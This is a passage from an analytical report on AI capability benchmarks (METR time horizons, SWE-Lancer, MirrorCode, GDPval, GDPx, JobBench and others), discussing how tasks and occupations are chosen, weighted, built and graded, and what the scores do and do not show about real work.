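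The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The first version of the measure showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks to 228, and the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, progress since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. The trend is less sensitive to errors in the measure's figures for how long the tasks take humans. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every way of handling these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

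### When models outran the tasks

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. A month earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

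METR's method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

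Because there was so little data at the top of the range, Opus 4.6's occasional failures on very easy tasks raised its 50% horizon. They flattened the whole curve, so it reached 50% later. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public lowered the figure to about seven hours, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 had done so well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

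By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, presents METR's new results, published on November 20. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

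In 2025, Rein said METR would be a lot more concerned if models reached a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, because a company might then be able to hand over weeks of research at a time. This was only a rule of thumb, and METR's trial of developers' productivity had already made Rein less sure of it. The online critique of OpenAI's red line proposed a halt at two months of work, which is between eight and nine working weeks. Models would reach that level in about 11 months at the present rate.

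Measuring performance on two-month tasks will be expensive. Rein thought that collecting human completion times for HCAST had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and few of those tasks took longer than a day. Each two-month task would need several people willing to spend two months on it, and some of them would fail.

### Freelance payouts and rebuilt programs

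Price is another way to put software tasks on a common scale. SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance projects, has more than 1,400 tasks from the online marketplace Upwork, worth $1 million in total. The tasks range from $50 bug fixes to new features worth $32,000.

In the engineering tasks, the model gets the code and a description of the problem, and submits a change. The evaluators then run end-to-end tests, which operate the finished program much as a user would, by opening pages and pressing buttons. In other tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between several freelancers' proposals. It passes if it picks the one the real manager picked.

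A model's hypothetical earnings are the full payout for each task it passes and nothing for the others. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned $208,050 of a possible $500,800 on the public part of the benchmark. Scoring in dollars gives large jobs much more weight, since one $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 fixes at $50. A model that is good at small repairs can therefore pass more tasks than another model and still earn less.

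These earnings would be a poor forecast of revenue. The payouts are what clients agreed to pay when only people could do the work. If a model could do a $50 repair for a few cents, competition would soon bring the price down. The benchmark also leaves out the work a freelancer does to find the job, agree on what the client wants and answer complaints afterwards.

MirrorCode, which METR developed with Epoch AI, tests much larger projects. The model must rebuild one of 25 existing programs, including bioinformatics and cryptography tools, without human help or access to the source code. It works from the documentation, example tests and the original program's output for any input. Epoch AI estimates that rebuilding the hardest of the programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI assistance.

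Many software benchmarks allow $1 to $10 of model spending per task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that a single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. If that program would have taken an engineer a month, or about 160 hours, the run cost around $16 per hour of human work, which is cheap if the result is usable. Claude Opus 4.7, the leading model in June 2026, solved 56% of the tasks.

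A reader commenting on the announcement objects that the programs are mostly collections of standard functions with little overall design, so a month-long task is really many small ones. The objection has some merit, because METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task. It probably applies less to the interpreters in the set (programs that run other programs), whose parts have to work together closely. But even these tasks come with a finished program that can be used to check exactly what the new one should do, which programmers seldom have.

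### Code that passes its tests

All of these benchmarks count a program as good if it passes automatic checks. In August 2025 METR tested that assumption on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, the large JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had already done these tasks, in 1.3 hours on average. One task was to write a function that cuts text at given positions without splitting an emoji or accented letter stored as several characters.

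An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted all 18 tasks. METR's *Research Update* first graded its work using tests the agent had not seen, which the human programmers had written for their own versions. The agent succeeded 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions to judge whether a maintainer could merge them into the project unchanged. None was good enough, including the four that had passed all the tests.

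| Problem | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or data types | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults, such as code that is hard to maintain | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the main function, the submissions that passed the tests were not much better than those that failed. Only four passed, so the percentages are very rough, but they show no sign that passing goes along with good documentation or readable code.

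The agent's work still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a submission up to standard, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Since the original work took about 78 minutes, a maintainer might save half an hour or more per task, minus the time spent reading unfamiliar code and finding its faults. These were METR's guesses, and the projects' maintainers might have been stricter or more lenient.

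The study also lets us check the time horizon against real work. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about an hour. With β at 1, as in the earlier example, the formula predicts a success rate of 1 / (1 + 1.3) = 43% on tasks of 1.3 hours, close to the 38% that METR found. So the agent did about as well at the core of real tasks as its horizon suggested, and the further shortfall came from the parts of the work that the tests did not cover.

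METR's study was small and tested a now-old model with a basic scaffold. Both projects are large and mature, with strict standards, whereas a company writing a tool for its own use might accept code with thin documentation. METR also saw the agent make partial progress on the softer requirements, and thought its performance on them might improve as fast as on the rest while still lagging behind.

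Newer evidence suggests that the gap has persisted across several generations of models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These horizons are extrapolations from Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, not direct measurements by METR, and employees may give agents some tasks that are vague or impossible. Still, the choice of curve can't explain much of the difference, because the 80% horizons of recent models at most doubled when METR tried reasonable alternatives to its own curve.

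Hong (2026) took a more direct approach in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, giving six models real work tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. Epoch is one small employer, and research institutes may have stricter standards than most employers, but these were the strongest public models in November 2026.

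### From software to other work

METR's graph is widely known outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share it often imply, or say outright, that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires assuming both that models are about as good at other office work as at software and that they are improving at it about as fast.

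METR made rougher estimates of time horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth in many of them but very different levels. Rein told AXRP that horizons for answering difficult science questions were close to those for software. The horizon for operating ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and clicking was only a couple of minutes when software's was about two hours. That sixtyfold gap is about six doublings, so at four months per doubling, Rein's best guess for software, screen work would be two years behind. Self-driving seemed to improve more slowly than software, so the gap between them would widen.

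A good programming agent has to follow long instructions, keep track of what it has done, notice when something goes wrong and try another way. These skills should be useful in many office jobs. The sales quotation task in GDPval requires all of them, and a model could also write a short script to calculate the prices. Software scores are probably most informative about work that consists of reading files and producing other files.

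METR's suite does little to test other abilities. Its tasks are almost entirely text, involve no colleagues or clients, and come with instructions for what to do. One of Rein's colleagues would not call any of them messy, because each is scored automatically, whereas the hard part of real work is often deciding what to do. Even among METR's fairly tidy tasks, agents did worse on the messier ones than expected from their length.

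METR tested judgment more directly in its November 2026 update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised and said that understanding such tasks would take much more work.

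Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so these results matter both for METR's reason for testing software and for attempts to forecast office work. A model can have a week-long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer and still be bad at choosing which experiment to run. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and math, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear. If AI models can learn to grade subjective work well enough to supply the reward, the difference in performance between the two kinds of task may shrink.

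To find out how far software skill transfers, an evaluator would have to predict scores in another field from software scores alone, and then test the prediction. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, suggested setting aside a fifth of METR's tasks for this purpose. Rein replied that the reserved tasks would have to differ from the others in some systematic way, and that METR had not yet done this. A convincing test might use tasks in bookkeeping, event planning and handling customer complaints, graded by professionals. It should compare the scores themselves as well as how the models rank, since scores in two fields can be correlated but far apart.

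Even a successful prediction would not show whether Epoch AI's correlations come from a general ability or from separate training in each field. An AI company could find out by training two copies of a model the same way, except for giving one extra practice at software, and testing both on other work. Outsiders can't run this experiment on leading models.

Averages can also hide a missing skill. Filan said that if self-improvement takes five abilities, there is a huge difference between an AI that has four of them and one that has all five. The same is true of a job. If a model writes a company's software perfectly but can't find out what customers want, the company still needs somebody to talk to them, even if the model's score on software tasks goes up.

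## Choosing occupations and tasks by GDP, wages or expected value

An evaluator testing models on work beyond software has to choose a sample of occupations, because O*NET lists far more than anyone can practically test. The same model can score differently depending on the sample.

OpenAI published its rule for choosing GDPval's occupations in enough detail for others to repeat it. Other evaluators have since chosen occupations or tasks by expected revenue, by what workers want to delegate, or from a list of occupations with no economic ranking.

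### How OpenAI chose 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues worked down from industries to single assignments:

1. They took every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, measured by value added. Nine sectors qualified, and together they produce about 76% of GDP. Construction, transport, hotels and restaurants are among those left out.
2. They assigned each occupation to a single sector, the one that employs the most people in that occupation.
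3. They had GPT-4o label each occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or manual, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total. Tasks count for more in this total if O*NET rates them as more relevant, important and frequent.
4. Within each sector, they ranked the remaining occupations by wage bill (the number of workers times their average pay) and took the top five.
5. They collected 30 tasks for each occupation and put five of them in the public set.

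Eight of the nine sectors have five occupations each and retail trade has four, for a total of 44. The last of the four in retail trade is private detectives and investigators, who together earn only $2.4 billion a year, which suggests that the sector had no other digital occupations to include. The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

In the first version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues gave the same rule without explaining the cutoffs. In the revised version, they say they could not afford to collect tasks for every industry, or for every occupation within an industry, so they began with the largest. The 5% and top-five cutoffs are therefore budget decisions, and OpenAI plans to add more industries.

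General and operations managers work in every industry, but the second step places them all in retail because more of them work there than in any other sector. OpenAI required its experts to have worked in both the occupation and the sector, so this occupation's tasks come from retail managers. Those tasks represent an occupation whose workers earn $477 billion a year across the whole economy, the most of any occupation in the set.

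### What counts as digital

Some jobs only just pass the 60% rule that decides which jobs can enter the test. Counter and rental clerks scored 63.9%, with ten of their sixteen tasks labeled digital. One of the ten, advising customers on the use and care of merchandise, carries 6.5% of the weight. If GPT-4o had labeled that task manual, the clerks would have scored 57.3% and been excluded.

It could easily have done so. GPT-4o labeled greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual, although this is much the same kind of conversation. The prompt offered only two choices, "primarily manual/physical" and "primarily digital/knowledge work", and a face-to-face conversation doesn't clearly fit either. A high digital score means that a job involves little manual work, but much of the rest may still happen face to face.

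Patwardhan and colleagues checked their labels against an older framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Occupations with more digital tasks scored higher on non-routine mental work and lower on manual work. This is good evidence that the labels are sensible on average across hundreds of occupations, but weak evidence about borderline cases such as rental clerks or recreation workers, who scored 62.5%.

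Evaluators disagree about whether to include registered nurses. GDPval includes them because GPT-4o classed 81% of their work as non-manual, and their wage bill of $323 billion is the second largest in the benchmark. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), an earlier benchmark set in a simulated software company, left nurses out because their work requires extensive physical labor. Both decisions are defensible, since nurses do write care plans and keep records, but GDPval can test only the written part of their work. Its $3 trillion figure nevertheless includes their full pay. Removing only the 19% that GPT-4o considered manual would lower the total by about $61 billion.

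### GDP chooses the sectors but does not weight the score

GDPval uses GDP only to choose its nine sectors. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each counts equally in the overall win rate. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, have the same weight as general and operations managers, who together earn 265 times that amount.

The table adds up the occupational wage bills that Patwardhan and colleagues list for each sector.

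| Sector | Share of US GDP | Wages of the chosen occupations | Share of all chosen wages | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2% | 11% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 4% | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 7% | 11% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 25% | 11% |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | $586 billion | 20% | 11% |
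| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 14% | 11% |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19% | 9% |
| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | $259 billion | 9% | 11% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 1% | 11% |

Real estate is the largest sector by GDP and one of the smallest by wages, because much of its value added is rent on buildings. Weighting by GDP would make real estate 18% of the score, almost nine times its share of wages. Replacing the current equal weights with GDP weights would therefore change the score quite differently from replacing them with wage weights.

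Suppose a test has two occupations. A model wins 80% of comparisons in the first and 40% in the second, and the second occupation's wage bill is three times as large:

equal weights: (80 + 40) / 2 = 60%
wage weights: (1 × 80 + 3 × 40) / 4 = 50%

The model and its work are the same under equal weights and wage weights. Equal weights make a model look better than wage weights do if it does best in occupations with small wage bills, and worse if it does best in those with large ones. Wage bills are public, so anyone who has the win rates by occupation can convert one score to the other.

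Weighting tasks by wages would make the score less reliable, however. General managers, registered nurses and software developers together earn 35% of the $3 trillion, so their 15 tasks, out of 220 in the public set, would determine more than a third of the score. Equal weights limit how much a few odd tasks can affect the score. The proper weights would also change over time, as automation made some kinds of work cheaper.

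Equal weights are reasonable for comparing two models across many kinds of office work. Estimating how much paid work a model could do requires wage weights, as well as some idea of how much of each job the tasks represent.

### How much of each job the tasks cover

GDPval's public set covers 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks, or 14%. The 1,470 are probably the tasks listed for GDPval's 44 occupations, about 33 for each, since O*NET's full list is many times longer. If so, the public set leaves out about six in seven of the tasks in those occupations. The full set has six times as many assignments and presumably covers more.

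Measured coverage is much higher with broader categories. The same public tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities (63%) and 25 of its 35 skills (71%). OpenAI's claim that GDPval covers most work activities is therefore correct, but it depends on categories as broad as "getting information", which includes both looking up a price and investigating insurance fraud.

The number of occupations can also exaggerate how varied the work is. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing. Nurses, lawyers and purchasing agents do very different jobs, but the parts of those jobs that produce a file are more alike.

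Adding occupations is the simplest remedy. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, adds GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks from the data company Snorkel AI. The tasks cover 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the combined total to 80. They also take longer, with a median of 4 hours of expert time compared with 2.34 for the public GDPval tasks, and usually come with six reference files instead of one. But GDPWorks has only about two tasks per occupation, and the paper says that it is not a GDP-weighted sample.

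### Forty-three benchmarks and the labor market

Despite its gaps, GDPval covers more kinds of work than most tests of AI agents. *TheAgentCompany* argued in 2024 that evaluators chose tasks with little thought for how important or time-consuming they were. Some research teams had chosen tasks from records of their own web use, which produced tests suited to computer science academics.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (2026) collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks for *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They included a benchmark only if the AI had to act step by step in an interactive environment and at least some of the tasks resembled real work.

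They then built two classifications from O*NET. One sorts work into 23 job families, such as legal work or management, and then into occupations and tasks. The other sorts it by activity, with 41 activities at the most detailed level. GPT-5 read each benchmark task and assigned it to every category that fit in both classifications. For instance, "Build a music recommendation system" could go under computing or media.

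Many benchmarks contain thousands of nearly identical tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added almost no coverage. This left 10,288 tasks to classify. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5's classifications about 90% of the time, and most disagreements came from vaguely worded tasks.

Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4%). GDPval covered the most activities, at 24 (58.5%), and tied for the most job families, at 11 (47.8%). OpenAI counted 26 activities for the same public tasks, so the two separate mappings gave similar counts.

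The benchmark tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which by the study's count employs 7.6% of American workers. Other fields that also rely on computers had very few:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also concentrated on two work activities, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the study weights jobs by how important each activity is to them. Very few benchmark tasks required dealing with other people, though most jobs do.

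Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers choose tasks more for convenience than for employment or economic value. Programming tasks are easy to write down and check, which was also one of METR's reasons for testing software. Wang and colleagues accept that better software skills may speed up work in other fields, which could justify some of the focus on programming.

The percentages count tasks without weighting them by how much attention AI companies pay to them. A new coding benchmark would raise computing's share even if no company ever used it. GDPval supplied only 220 of the 10,288 classified tasks, or about 2%, but it is the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of major new models, according to *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). GDPval's 44 occupations include seven managers' jobs, as well as lawyers. The tests that companies advertise may therefore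 be less lopsided than the full collection.

### Choosing fields by expected revenue

Kan, Megalaa and Patel of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, criticize GDPval's popularity in a November 2026 post that launched a rival benchmark called GDPx. They think it is a mistake to build a general test on shares of GDP or on O*NET, because they believe the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from the few sectors where the strongest models bring high returns.

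GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, recursive self-improvement, hardware design, materials science, alignment and software engineering. By design, it excludes government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate together produce a quarter of US GDP.

Three weeks later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave a more specific reason in a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They argue that many tasks already don't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, and that even fewer tasks will justify paying for the next generations of models. This is a sensible point about the market for the most expensive models. If a cheap model writes a property listing as well as the best one does, no estate agent will pay for the best one, and a test of property listings won't show which company leads.

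If cheap models took over most of the paperwork in real estate and government, the effect on employment could be very large even though frontier models brought in almost no revenue from that work. GDPx is designed to follow the market for frontier models, so an economist who wants to know which jobs will change would still need something closer to GDPval.

The choice of fields also depends on a forecast of where revenue will be concentrated, which Kan and colleagues present as a belief. GDPx scores cannot test this forecast, because a benchmark without insurance tasks, for example, cannot show that models have become good at insurance. Figures for AI companies' revenue by industry would be a better check. The list of fields also does not follow strictly from the revenue argument, since it includes alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), which matters a great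 deal for safety but seems unlikely to supply much of the first trillion dollars.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its newsletter, the launch post was for paying subscribers, and the firm is hiring to build a second version of the benchmark. According to its *GDPx* website, 14 data partners made the tasks, and their logos appear beside their fields. Kan and colleagues attribute much of the recent improvement on benchmarks to startups that build specialized training environments for AI models. A startup that sells training material for chip design benefits when a prominent test lists chip design among the most valuable fields and shows that models are still bad at it.

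The 11 fields may still be the right ones, and specialists may well write better tasks than generalists would. But nine of the fields have just one partner each, so a model's score in law, for example, depends on one company's idea of legal work.

### Choosing what workers want to delegate

Another criticism of GDPval is that it ignores the people who do the work. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue that tests based on economic value tell "a replacement story", in which AI takes the employee's place. They would rather test the duties that workers want to hand over.

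Li and colleagues drew on WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated the O*NET duties of their own occupations from 1 to 5 by how much they wanted AI to take them over. They kept occupations with an average above 3, the middle of the scale, and ranked them by total wages. Within the chosen occupations, they used only duties that also scored above 3 and that a computer-based test could represent and grade. This gave them 130 tasks in 35 occupations.

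The technical sales representative, whose quotation for medical equipment was the first example of a GDPval task, also appears in *JobBench*. The paper compares a GDPval task, revising a quotation, with the duty that workers in this job most want to delegate, preparing presentations and proposals that explain a product. In the corresponding JobBench task, the model must prepare a complete response to a customer's request for bids by combining a site survey, internal prices, the product catalog and a competitor's quote, and verifying certifications. For reporters, one GDPval task is to edit an article using a packet of sources, whereas a JobBench task is to check facts across several years of water-quality data.

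JobBench's versions look more like the laborious part of the job. But the comparison uses only one of GDPval's 30 tasks for each occupation, so it can't show that GDPval misses these duties altogether.

Workers' wishes are a good guide to which tools they would welcome and be more likely to use. They are a weaker guide to economic effects, because employers usually decide what to buy. An employer may automate a task its staff enjoy if that saves enough money. Even when workers want to delegate a task, AI may replace some of them. If reporters hand over their fact-checking to AI, their newspaper might publish better stories or employ fewer reporters.

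JobBench is also closer to GDPval than its criticism of GDPval suggests. It still ranks eligible occupations by wages, and both tests exclude work that a computer can't do. The main difference is that JobBench selects duties within each occupation, while GDPval's experts drew on their own past work and then matched it to O*NET.

### Putting a price on each task

*$OneMillion-Bench* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) prices every task instead of ranking occupations. The price is an hourly wage multiplied by the time a senior professional would need, which two or three experts estimate. The benchmark has 400 tasks, 80 each in finance, law, health care, natural science and industry. Half of the tasks in each field are set in China and priced in yuan. The other 200 tasks are global and together priced at $1,008,370.

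In one finance task, the model plays an actuary who must explain how life insurers calculated their reserves under older rules. In the global half, the average law task is worth $7,666, based on 31 hours of work at $243 an hour. The average natural science task is worth less, at $1,907, mainly because scientists earn about a third as much per hour as lawyers.

Yang and colleagues did not use these prices to choose the fields or to weight them. They gave each of the five fields 80 tasks, and the overall score is a plain average of the field scores. Health care and natural science each contribute a fifth of the score, although health care accounts for 32% of the dollar value in the global half and natural science for less than 8%. As in GDPval, the economic figures that the benchmark is named for do not affect its headline result.

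The hourly rates contain a small error as well. Some wage sources leave out benefits such as health insurance, and Yang and colleagues multiply these wages by 1.3 to make up for it. They cite official figures of $33.02 an hour in wages and $15.03 in benefits:

benefits as a share of total pay: 15.03 / 48.05 = 31%
multiplier from wages to total pay: 48.05 / 33.02 = 1.46

The 1.3 seems to come from the first line, but the conversion should use the second. Prices based on wages alone are therefore about 11% too low, although the uncertainty in the experts' time estimates could easily be larger.

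A more basic weakness is that hours times wages measures what the work costs to produce rather than its value to the customer. Two reports that each take 30 hours at the same wage get the same price, even if one saves a company from a lawsuit and nobody reads the other. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks, tries to get closer to what customers would pay. For about 20% of its tasks, practitioners supplied prices based on similar work they had outsourced online. Three experts estimated the other prices, taking into account the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay, so most of the prices still depend partly on wages.

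Some valuable work is unpaid. *LifeVal* (2026) sorts consumer tasks into the categories used in time-use surveys and estimates how much people would be willing to pay in each. For the United States, it estimates $505 billion a year for household activities and services, and $329 billion for caring for and helping others, which includes home schooling and looking after adults. Stated willingness to pay is weaker evidence than wages actually paid, since nobody has to hand over the money. But any rule based on wages would miss these activities, however large their value.

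### Starting from a list of occupations

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) chooses occupations without ranking them economically. It begins with the 1,016 entries in O*NET and the federal government's standard classification of occupations. GPT-4o mini screened every entry for professional work whose main product can be made at a computer and checked objectively. After the researchers merged variants of the same job, 117 occupations remained, out of 867 in the federal classification.

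They grouped these into 51 fields by kind of work and product, and an occupation could appear in more than one. They then added four fields for newer kinds of work missing from the 2018 classification. The 55 fields range from manufacturing operations to protein design and animation. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks so far, including some that still need a final check.

This approach can find work that a ranking by GDP or wages would miss. An occupation with few workers can still get its own field, and GDPval's limit of five occupations per sector doesn't apply. Sun and colleagues classified 16 earlier benchmarks by the same 55 fields and found that 13 fields appeared in none of them. That count favors their own test, since any benchmark will look complete when judged by categories its makers chose. But Wang and colleagues also found large gaps using different categories, so the gaps are probably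 real.

A list of occupations does not show how much each one matters. A field with a few thousand specialists may get as many tasks as one with a million workers. Outside experts submitted 960 of the exam's 1,490 tasks and the organizers commissioned the other 530, so an average over all tasks partly reflects which experts volunteered. Sun and colleagues hope that progress on their exam will begin to show up as "real economic transformation", but the exam would need economic weights before anyone could read its score as a measure of economic change.

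Requiring that a computer can check the result also excludes many tasks. Sun and colleagues would reject an assignment to design a role-playing game with monsters, because it has no objectively correct result, but would accept one to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original. Employers pay for both, but deciding what the game should be like is a large part of a designer's job. The test therefore has some of the bias toward checkable work that Wang and colleagues found in agent benchmarks generally.

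### Filtering tasks by difficulty

After choosing the fields, evaluators often filter tasks by difficulty rather than economic value. They remove tasks that are too easy or too hard for current models, so that the benchmark can distinguish good models from better ones.

Yang and colleagues keep a new task only if several leading AI agents fail it, and they recheck tasks on which every agent does badly, in case they are impossible. Kan and colleagues describe the expertise needed to write finance or cybersecurity tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time. GDPval's screening was milder. OpenAI's models flagged tasks that seemed too simple, such as five minutes of work, and human experts made the final decisions.

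When easy tasks are removed from a test, the score no longer measures the share of work a model can do. Suppose a field consists of 100 equally common tasks, and an evaluator discards the 70 that the best models can already do. A new model that can do those 70 and six of the remaining 30 scores 6/30 = 20%, although it can do 76% of the work in the field. The score is useful for comparing models, but reading it as the share of the field's work that AI can do would underestimate that share by 56 percentage points.

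JobBench filters tasks in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each candidate task and kept it only if the agents, between them, met more than 90% of the grading criteria. This is a sensible way to catch faulty criteria, because a criterion that no agent meets may be wrong. But it also removes sound tasks that no current model can do, which are the parts of a job an employer would still need a person to do.

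## How work tasks are built and graded

After choosing an occupation, evaluators have to turn part of it into an assignment that a model can complete alone and a grader can mark. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a web page by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reproduces one GDPval assignment in full. The model plays an audio technician for a touring band and has to draw a stage plot, a one-page plan showing each venue where to put the microphones and speakers. The request lists all five musicians' needs. For example, the drummer sings but doesn't wear an earpiece, so the plan must include a speaker at about the ten o'clock position, and the bass player also plays an accordion that needs its own connection box.

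A technician would normally learn these things by talking to the band, but the model can't, so the expert who wrote the task had to include them all in the request.

### Three ways to turn work into a test

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals to write the tasks in GDPval, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten. These experts had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Each expert wrote a request based on their own work and supplied the finished product, or deliverable. A generalist then checked that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that another professional could do it with the material provided. A further reviewer worked with the expert until the task was good enough. Each task went through five reviews on average.

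This process produces clear requests. Professionals grading the models' work rated 89% of the requests as about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work, and 8% as underspecified. This is good evidence that the tasks resemble well-written instructions, though many real instructions are less clear.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work that people had already finished. The researchers posted jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork to buy samples of freelancers' past projects, and paid $41 on average for each. Roughly 200 of the 240 projects came from these posts. Most of the others were pieces the researchers found online, whose creators gave permission and reported their hours and price. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 29, because a few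 were very long. One project is to make a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds from photographs. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

A real project is better evidence of demand than a task an expert made up, because somebody usually paid for it. But the researchers could not take a random sample of freelance work. Freelancers could sell only projects they had permission to share. The researchers also excluded work that needs physical labor, work that a web page can't display well (such as programming a site's server), and work whose effects take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They collected 550 projects from freelancers and kept fewer than half. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and, as Brand and Burnham point out, leans toward multimedia work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening.

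The briefs may also be more complete than the originals. The freelancers who provided them already knew how each project had turned out, and could have included details that the client mentioned only halfway through.

For *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI development, had professionals act out entire projects. Teams of investment bankers, management consultants or corporate lawyers took roles such as partner and analyst, while one expert played the customer. Over five to ten days, they sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. The files from each project, 166 on average, made up a "world", and experts then wrote 480 tasks set in 33 of these worlds.

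In one task, the model must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. Brand and Burnham note that the task's file system also contains privacy laws from outside Europe and documents about an unrelated client. Finding the right document is part of most office jobs, but GDPval doesn't test this skill because its tasks come with only the files needed.

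However, the assignments in APEX-Agents are narrower than the settings they are placed in. In 88% of them, the model only has to write a reply. One asks for a single ratio, calculated from a share price in one file and an earnings figure in another. The experts also revised their tasks to make them harder after seeing leading models' answers, so the tasks may not be typical of the work.

Vidgen and colleagues did check their tasks on people who had not seen them before. Experts attempted 96 of the tasks from scratch, and this exposed minor faults in 10% of them. The attempts took 1.37 hours on average, whereas the estimate for those tasks was 1.70 hours, or 24% too high. (The paper puts the error at 33%, but that compares the real times for the sample with the estimate for the whole benchmark.)

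To build JobBench, Li and colleagues had workers sketch tasks from their own occupations, then used AI to help expand the sketches into instructions, files and grading criteria. In the harder half of the benchmark, just over half of the files are real public records, and the rest are synthetic. The sources sometimes contradict each other, and the model has to work out which to trust.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
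|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts write them from their own work | Freelancers sell finished projects | Experts act out a project, then write tasks about it |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Files provided | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grading | Experts compare the model's work with a professional's | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work | An AI judge applies a list of criteria |

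### What the tasks leave out

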